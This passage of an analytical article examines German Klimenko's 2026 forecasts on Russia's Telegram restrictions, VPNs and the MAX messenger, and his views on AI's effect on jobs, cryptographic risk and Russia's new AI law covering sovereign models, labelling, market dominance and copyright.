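Klimenko no longer thinks a block can make Telegram useless. In Говорит Москва's *Герман Клименко предрёк ужесточение ограничений в отношении Telegram* (2026), he said on 5 August that nobody could cut off such services completely, but that they would shrink. From watching China, Iran and many other countries, he had concluded that a government can tighten restrictions up to "a limit" but no further. He said, for example, that he could not imagine a systems administrator left without a connection. He expected Roskomnadzor to keep tightening restrictions.

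This is a better account than his 2018 forecast, when he expected users to leave Telegram and more joined instead. It is also much harder to prove wrong, because he did not say how small Telegram would become or how long that would take. His two examples, China and Iran, had different outcomes. Chinese users already had WeChat when their government blocked Telegram in 2015, and few of them missed it. Telegram had tens of millions of users in Iran when a court there banned it in 2018, and many kept using it. Russia in 2026 looks more like Iran, because Telegram was already part of everyday life in Russia, used by ministries, the press, the army and ordinary people.

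The argument also weakens his reason for wanting the block. If a service shrinks without disappearing, casual users will leave first. Those with the skill or motive to stay will remain, including the criminals whose anonymity he has complained about since 2015.

### Durov's libertarianism and the case against blocking

Two days earlier Klimenko had explained why he thought Durov would not give way. In Говорит Москва's *Герман Клименко объяснил «либертарианством» бездействие Павла Дурова в отношении Telegram* (2026), he said Durov had a "cognitive distortion" but sincerely believed in what he was doing. His example was the drug trade, in which couriers in Russia commonly hide packages for buyers to collect. Klimenko said investigators could not get to these couriers. By his account, when he raised this with Durov directly, Durov replied, "Let the law enforcement agencies work better." Klimenko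 called this libertarianism taken to an absolute extreme, with no regard for the people living alongside him.

Only Klimenko has reported this exchange, and he did not date it. The brief reply he attributes to Durov has a serious argument behind it: police have other ways to investigate a drug ring, whereas a messenger that opens its users' conversations to the state exposes all of them. Telegram made the technical version of this argument during the first dispute, saying that the keys to its "secret chats" exist only on users' devices, so it had nothing to hand over. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 ruling on a case brought by a Telegram user, the European Court of Human Rights accepted much of this reasoning. It found that forcing a service to decrypt such messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for everyone.

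Rights groups add that a block harms people who have done nothing wrong. The free-expression group Article 19 and dozens of other organisations condemned the 2018 block for restricting speech and taking down many unrelated websites.

Klimenko's complaint is still partly valid. Most Telegram conversations are not secret chats, and the company holds the keys to the ordinary ones, so it cannot always claim to be unable to comply. But by 2026 his portrayal of Durov as someone who believed that nobody should ever interfere was out of date. In September 2024, a month after Durov's arrest in France, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules.

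### VPNs: malware, a domestic service and the September rumour

Klimenko warned on 27 June 2026 that people who want to reach a blocked site install the first VPN they come across, "especially when they see the word 'free'". Вести.ru reported that he said the number of infected phones and computers was growing, but he gave no figures. He advised Russians to install software from RuStore, a Russian app store, and to find an antivirus program.

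On 3 December CNews reported that the security company Bi.Zone had found, in less than a month, more than 30 sites offering Android malware disguised as a secure "state" VPN. Some of it could install programs that steal banking details. The criminals were exploiting trust in the government as well as the appeal of something free. Downloading only from an official store would protect users from these sites. But Klimenko himself says the trouble starts when people cannot reach what they want, and his advice does not address that cause.

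The idea of a state VPN came from the authorities' own difficulties with blocking. In spring 2026 the digital ministry enlisted Sber, Yandex and the online retailer Ozon to turn away visitors using VPNs, while Valery Fadeev, who heads the presidential human rights council, said that banning VPNs was impossible. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, blames a "scattershot approach" to censorship. The blocking periodically cut Russian programmers off from the code-sharing site GitHub and from the Linux and Python repositories. On 8 June Roskomnadzor met technology companies and proposed a single state VPN for developers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s internet crackdown is cutting developers off from GitHub and Python* (2026). Klimenko had suggested state VPNs four days earlier, but only for officials.

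Говорит Москва had already published Klimenko's comments on the obstacles to a domestic VPN on 1 April, under a headline that did not name them. By 9 June, the mobile operator Beeline was nevertheless offering a "white VPN". The news site Infox (2026) reported that it gave access to Spotify, Netflix and other foreign services that did not work in Russia but were legal for Russians to use.

Trust is a harder obstacle than engineering for a VPN run by the state or a licensed operator. As RFE/RL's *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN* points out, Russians turned to VPNs to read uncensored news without government interference, which such a service cannot offer. Industry experts cited in TechRadar's *Russia’s solution to its VPN crackdown breaking the internet* feared that the developers' VPN would allow surveillance and create a "privileged tier" of users.

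In July another specialist predicted a new wave of VPN blocking, and there was talk that it would come in September, when Russia was due to vote for a new Duma. Klimenko disagreed, telling Говорит Москва on 21 July that the elections explained the many rumours, which also included resignations and mobilisation. He said Roskomnadzor worked to its own schedule, which depended on its equipment and on time. His August forecast of tighter restrictions fits with this, since he expected steady pressure with no special date.

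### The missing subject: MAX

The state's preferred replacement for Telegram is MAX, which VK launched in 2025. DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) says the app combines messaging with public services and other everyday functions. Many people have joined under pressure. *The Kremlin Really Wants Russians To Switch To A New State-Backed Messenger* describes a woman in St Petersburg who quit her job at a municipal agency to avoid installing it, and Siberian students whose universities threatened to bar them from final exams. *In Ukraine’s occupied territories, the Kremlin’s messaging app Max*, by Reporters Without Borders, condemns the app as a tool of digital control that harvests all of its users' data. The organisation also says MAX is rapidly becoming the most used messenger in Russia.

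Klimenko readily promoted ICQ in 2018 but does not appear to have said anything notable about MAX. This leaves a gap in his argument about shrinking services, because ordinary users are much more likely to give up Telegram if their families, schools and employers have already moved elsewhere.

### His 2026 forecasts so far

Telegram was still in use at the end of the year. Флячик (2026), in *«Я в дупі»*, reported on 27 November that strange messages had appeared in the Telegram channel of the governor of Khabarovsk region, and CNews was still linking to its own channel on 3 December. A governor and a trade publication are not typical users, and neither example shows how many Russians had left Telegram. In early October, BFM.ru reported the clearest VPN incident after the September date. A Krasnoyarsk businessman's foreign VPN server had suddenly stopped working, although he had registered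 it with Roskomnadzor. The problem was later fixed.

| Date (2026) | What Klimenko forecast | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | No special crackdown on VPNs in September | Probably right. BFM.ru reported a failure of one approved business VPN, but no sudden collapse is known |
| 28 July | No unblocking of Telegram before the war ends, barring a miracle | Open. No restoration of access is known |
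| 29–31 July | Telegram may be ruled extremist and fully banned soon | Had not happened, as far as is known. He said only that it might |
| 5 August | Restrictions will tighten and Telegram will shrink, but not vanish | Right that it would survive. Without user figures, the shrinking is unproven |

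## Artificial intelligence, jobs and Russia's AI law

Nobody in Russia sets the pace of artificial intelligence. Participants at a security conference in September 2026 agreed that Russia already lagged behind the United States and China in developing and using AI, BFM.ru reported. Klimenko has commented on how this largely foreign technology will affect people and how Russia is regulating it.

### Which jobs go first

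On 15 September 2026 Klimenko told the state news service Вести that AI could displace call-centre workers and lawyers who mainly do routine paperwork. According to regions.ru's *ИИ и рынок труда* (2026), he said programmers had come under pressure first, then couriers, and that call centres and much of the legal sector would soon follow. He stressed that he did not mean all lawyers. He accepted that earlier technologies had often created new jobs, but was alarmed by the current pace because people could not keep track of which occupations were affected.

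Klimenko's choices of call centres and routine legal paperwork are plausible, because much of the work in both consists of standard answers and documents, which AI systems trained on text can produce. But he gave no figures, and a system that can do part of a job does not necessarily eliminate it. A company might automate simple calls and keep a smaller staff for difficult ones.

Couriers are an odd choice for second place, because replacing them takes robots as well as software. Dmitry Sergienkov, who runs the Russian recruitment site HeadHunter, expects physical work to be among the last affected. At the St Petersburg economic forum on 5 June, he said that AI would leave about 40% of occupations untouched in the near future, according to Известия's *На ПМЭФ назвали не подверженные замене ИИ отрасли* (2026). He said these were in the physical economy and robotics, where he expected labour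 shortages to continue.

Unlike Klimenko, Sergienkov gave a figure for the losses, forecasting that AI would fully replace 5–10% of occupations within five years. An occupation can lose half its workers and still exist, so the forecast is compatible with much wider disruption than the percentage suggests, and it does not contradict Klimenko's worry about speed. The Labour Ministry estimated that day that AI could replace 7.5% of work functions, rather than whole occupations, which might mean a small part of many people's jobs and no dismissals.

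### The hope of a ceiling

Klimenko ended his September remarks by saying he hoped AI would follow the "usual scenario", in which people reach the limit of what the technology can do, get used to it, and then turn to more important and interesting work.

He did not say what would impose the limit or when it might come. The nearest limit in Russia is computing power. BFM.ru reported that participants at the September conference expected the country to fall further behind the United States and China because it lacks computing power.

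A shortage of that kind would hold back Russian models while foreign ones kept improving. Most private employers in Russia may still use foreign models, so the shortage would not bring the pause he hoped for.

A ceiling would also help less than he implies. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, employers could keep installing existing systems, and call-centre jobs would keep disappearing. A ceiling would mainly stop AI from threatening more occupations, which would at least address his complaint that nobody can keep track.

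### Cryptography and the year 2000

On 7 December he told Говорит Москва that the world was in an industrial revolution and that AI's abilities and risks were visibly increasing. He was more impressed by AI solving real mathematical problems connected with cryptography than by it replacing programmers or people who churn out videos. He mentioned forecasts that the present cryptography market might collapse and a new one take its place, but he advised "healthy scepticism" and compared the danger to the year 2000 problem. "The problem existed, but it was solved," he said. He expected hard work everywhere, but no cataclysm.

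The year 2000 problem came from programs that stored only the last two digits of a year, so 2000 could look like 1900. Programmers spent years finding and correcting the affected code, and because of their repairs the date passed with few serious failures. Many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Klimenko's version is more accurate, and it is not an argument for doing nothing.

Cryptography resembles this in some ways. Banks, browsers, phones and government systems use encryption and digital signatures, often in software that nobody has examined for years. If a method becomes unsafe, the owners of these systems have to find every place that uses it and replace it. The work is slow but familiar, and engineers can start before anyone exploits the weakness.

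In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium found one such weakness in time, without AI. They broke SIKE, a proposed method for agreeing on encryption keys. Their program needed about an hour on a single processor core to recover a key at the lowest security level. Companies had used SIKE only in experiments, so the break did little damage. But SIKE was a candidate for a new American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and specialists had been examining it since 2017. The break therefore weakens Klimenko's comparison, because it shows that a replacement for old cryptography may itself be weak.

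Programmers in 1999 knew what the Y2K bug was and when it would matter, but nobody knows which AI or cryptographic method will fail next, or when. These methods also face attackers, whereas no one gained from causing two-digit-year errors. Someone who recorded encrypted messages in 2025 can read them later if the encryption method breaks, and a repair made in 2027 will not protect those messages.

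Russia faces a further difficulty that Klimenko did not mention when he said the problem concerned everyone. The year 2000 fault was public knowledge, but whoever finds a weakness in encryption can keep it secret. If AI finds the next weakness, it will probably be an American or Chinese system, because Russia lags in AI. A Russian bank could then be exposed to a fault that only foreigners know about.

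Yuri Maksimov, co-founder of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, was much more alarmed. He told the business outlet RBC that people in the industry were forecasting a "digital collapse" that could begin as early as February or March, and he proposed building a "Noah's ark" and preparing a disaster plan. His company sells protection against cyberattacks, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Still, his advice fits the year 2000 precedent better than Klimenko's tone does, because banks and governments also prepared contingency plans then. The two men disagree much more about how likely a disaster is than about whether there is work to do. If nothing has collapsed by April 2027, Klimenko will have been right about the timing, but that would be little evidence about the following years.

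### What the AI law covers

The government introduced its AI bill on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*, and the Duma passed it on 8 July. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. It replaced a much stricter draft that the digital ministry had published in March. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the drafters removed a ban on cross-border AI services, a category of "trusted models", and rules on liability and on who owns works made with AI.

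The final law applies to large foundation models, which are programs that can perform many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software, and contain at least one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, Yandex's YandexGPT and the state-controlled bank Sber's GigaChat all qualify. Narrow systems, such as those that recommend films or recognise number plates, are excluded. One billion is a low threshold, and Denuo notes that businesses now generally use models with three billion parameters or more.

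Most of the benefits go to two classes of Russian model, sovereign and national. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that, for a model to qualify as either, the Russian state or Russian citizens with no other nationality must control more than half of the developer's votes. The model must answer requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. It must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure the government has yet to write.

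A sovereign model must be Russian throughout, and its developer must be able to repeat the whole development process, including training. The developer of a national model may start from foreign components, even a complete foreign model, if they have an open licence. This concession is important because many Russian companies build on Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It is also consistent with Klimenko's view that Russia cannot quickly replace foreign technology.

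The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. Its rules on developers' obligations, copyright and labelling follow on 1 March 2027. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities have not yet set any penalties. According to the Duma's announcement, its chairman Vyacheslav Volodin, a former Kremlin official who had helped Klimenko into public life, said the chamber would have to return to the main provisions before the end of the year.

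### Critical infrastructure and the 2032 transition

The law lets the government list the areas where only sovereign or national models may be used, but does not itself reserve critical infrastructure for Russian models. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, had already indicated what would be on the list. In June he told reporters that the state sector and critical infrastructure should use Russian systems, but that the government was not considering banning foreign ones, according to the news agency ПРАЙМ. Private companies outside those areas could choose either.

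If the government closes an area to other models, organisations there may keep using the ones they already have until 1 September 2032, provided the model was in use in that area by 1 March 2027 and the data stay in Russia. Russian newspapers described this transition as a reprieve for foreign AI, which is true only under these conditions.

If the government puts banking on the list, a bank that already runs Qwen on its own servers in Moscow could keep it for more than five years. A bank that sends its customers' questions to a server in California would not qualify, and neither would an area that first adopted a foreign model in April 2027. The arrangement favours foreign models that can be downloaded over those available only as an online service, which in practice means Chinese open models over ChatGPT.

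### Labels and deepfakes

The March draft would have required labels on pictures, video and audio made with AI, but the final law makes labelling voluntary. The owner of a large model must let users add a warning to the files the model generates. Social networks and similar sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people attach such a warning when they post. Users may ignore both options unless a site's own rules require a label.

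Grigorenko presented the law as protection against deepfakes, which are realistic video, sound or images of a person made or altered with AI. In Российская газета's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he called it a legal framework and said the government was still working on measures to stop deepfake fraud. Voluntary labelling can help honest users, but it does not stop a fraudster who imitates a relative's voice, because he will not label the recording.

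This was part of the complaint made by Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian security group InfoWatch. She told BFM.ru on the day of the vote that the law had originally been meant to contain the risks of AI and now only prescribed its use. She later called its passage in a week unprecedented for the IT industry. Going by the date Digital Policy Alert gives, it took 13 days, which was still very fast for a text so different from the ministry's published March version.

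### Does the law create a monopoly?

Klimenko defended the law the day after the Duma passed it. According to BFM.ru's summary of the interview, he said the law was not about giving Yandex and Sber a monopoly. He said large companies would get only critical infrastructure, and everyone else had received everything they wanted. The headline quotes him as saying Russia would not have a state AI called "Max", an apparent reference to the messenger MAX, which the authorities have pressed people to use.

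He is right on the narrow point. No clause names Yandex or Sber, and any developer under Russian control can apply for either status. Starting from an open foreign model costs far less than training one from scratch, so a medium-sized company could realistically qualify. Most private businesses can also keep buying from anyone, so the comparison with MAX is fair.

The word "only" is harder to accept. Russia's 2017 law on critical infrastructure covers banking, energy, transport, communications, health care and other fields. These fields include some of the largest customers an AI company could have, and they can pay for long contracts. A developer that supplies them could use the money and experience to compete elsewhere.

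Lawyers at Firm.One, a Russian practice, reached a similar conclusion from competition law. In *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), they argue that entering the market requires large investments, computing power, electricity and data, and that state support and reserved areas add to the advantage of companies already in it. They think the antitrust authority could therefore find developers of sovereign and national models dominant. Dominance is legal in Russia, but a dominant company may not refuse access to data without good reason, discriminate between customers or obstruct competitors. The argument is thus both a warning to the big developers and an objection to the law. Smaller companies would have a remedy if the authority chose to act.

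Computing power may matter more than any clause of the law. At the September conference, Yandex's director of AI development warned that unequal access to it would hold Russia back. Russia's weakness in hardware, which Klimenko has lamented, makes training chips scarce, and this favours the companies that already own them. Their advantage is greatest in sovereign models, because developers of these cannot use a finished foreign model. The largest companies also have access to the government. BFM.ru reported that Sberbank and Yandex took part in a June meeting with Grigorenko on tax relief for AI.

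Critics of the revised bill told BFM.ru in early July that it failed to protect citizens' rights and could entrench the biggest companies, although some in the market preferred it to the previous version. In November BFM.ru quoted an expert who feared that a new digital ministry document would slow Russian models down with bureaucracy. This would affect small developers most, because large companies can more easily pay staff to handle the paperwork.

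Whether Klimenko's claim holds depends on decisions the government has not yet made. If the list of reserved areas is short and the approval process is cheap and predictable, his claim would largely hold. If the list is long and only a few models pass the check, Yandex and Sber could get most of the protected market, even though no law grants it to them.

### What authors object to

Creative workers have a different grievance. From March 2027, developers will be allowed to train sovereign and national models on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers such as a paywall. The law does not mention payment, and Denuo assumes this use will be free. If a novelist posts chapters openly to attract readers, companies could use them to train products that may compete with her work.

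Lawyers had raised the problem before the bill reached the Duma. The presidential council on civil legislation found that parts of the original draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. In May Alexander Zhuravlev, managing partner of the law firm ЭБР, told the newspaper Коммерсантъ that training AI on authors' texts hardly counted as quotation, which copyright law normally allows without permission. Parliament responded with a separate exception. Two weeks after the vote, senior Duma member Pavel Krasheninnikov was still calling on legislators to protect intellectual property as AI develops, according to Ведомости.

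Klimenko's interview covered creative workers' complaints, and he generally held that the law had satisfied everyone outside the large companies. Authors are clearly not satisfied. His position is consistent with his stance as an adviser in 2016, when he wanted to postpone strict copyright enforcement for the sake of the economy.

The clause may prove narrower than developers hope. It permits copying by "short-term recording" in a computer's memory, according to a post on the forum Linux.org.ru that reproduces the text. Developers normally keep their training data for months or years, and the maker of a sovereign model would probably need to keep it to repeat the training, as the law requires. The government or the courts will have to decide how to reconcile the short-term limit with the requirement that training be repeatable.

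The exception also gives competitors a reason to side with authors, because it covers only sovereign and national models. A Russian company whose model has neither status must negotiate with rights holders for material that an approved rival can use for free. The approved rival also gets access to data from state information systems. These advantages apply across the whole market, including ordinary consumer services, and are the best evidence against Klimenko's assurance that large companies would receive only critical infrastructure.
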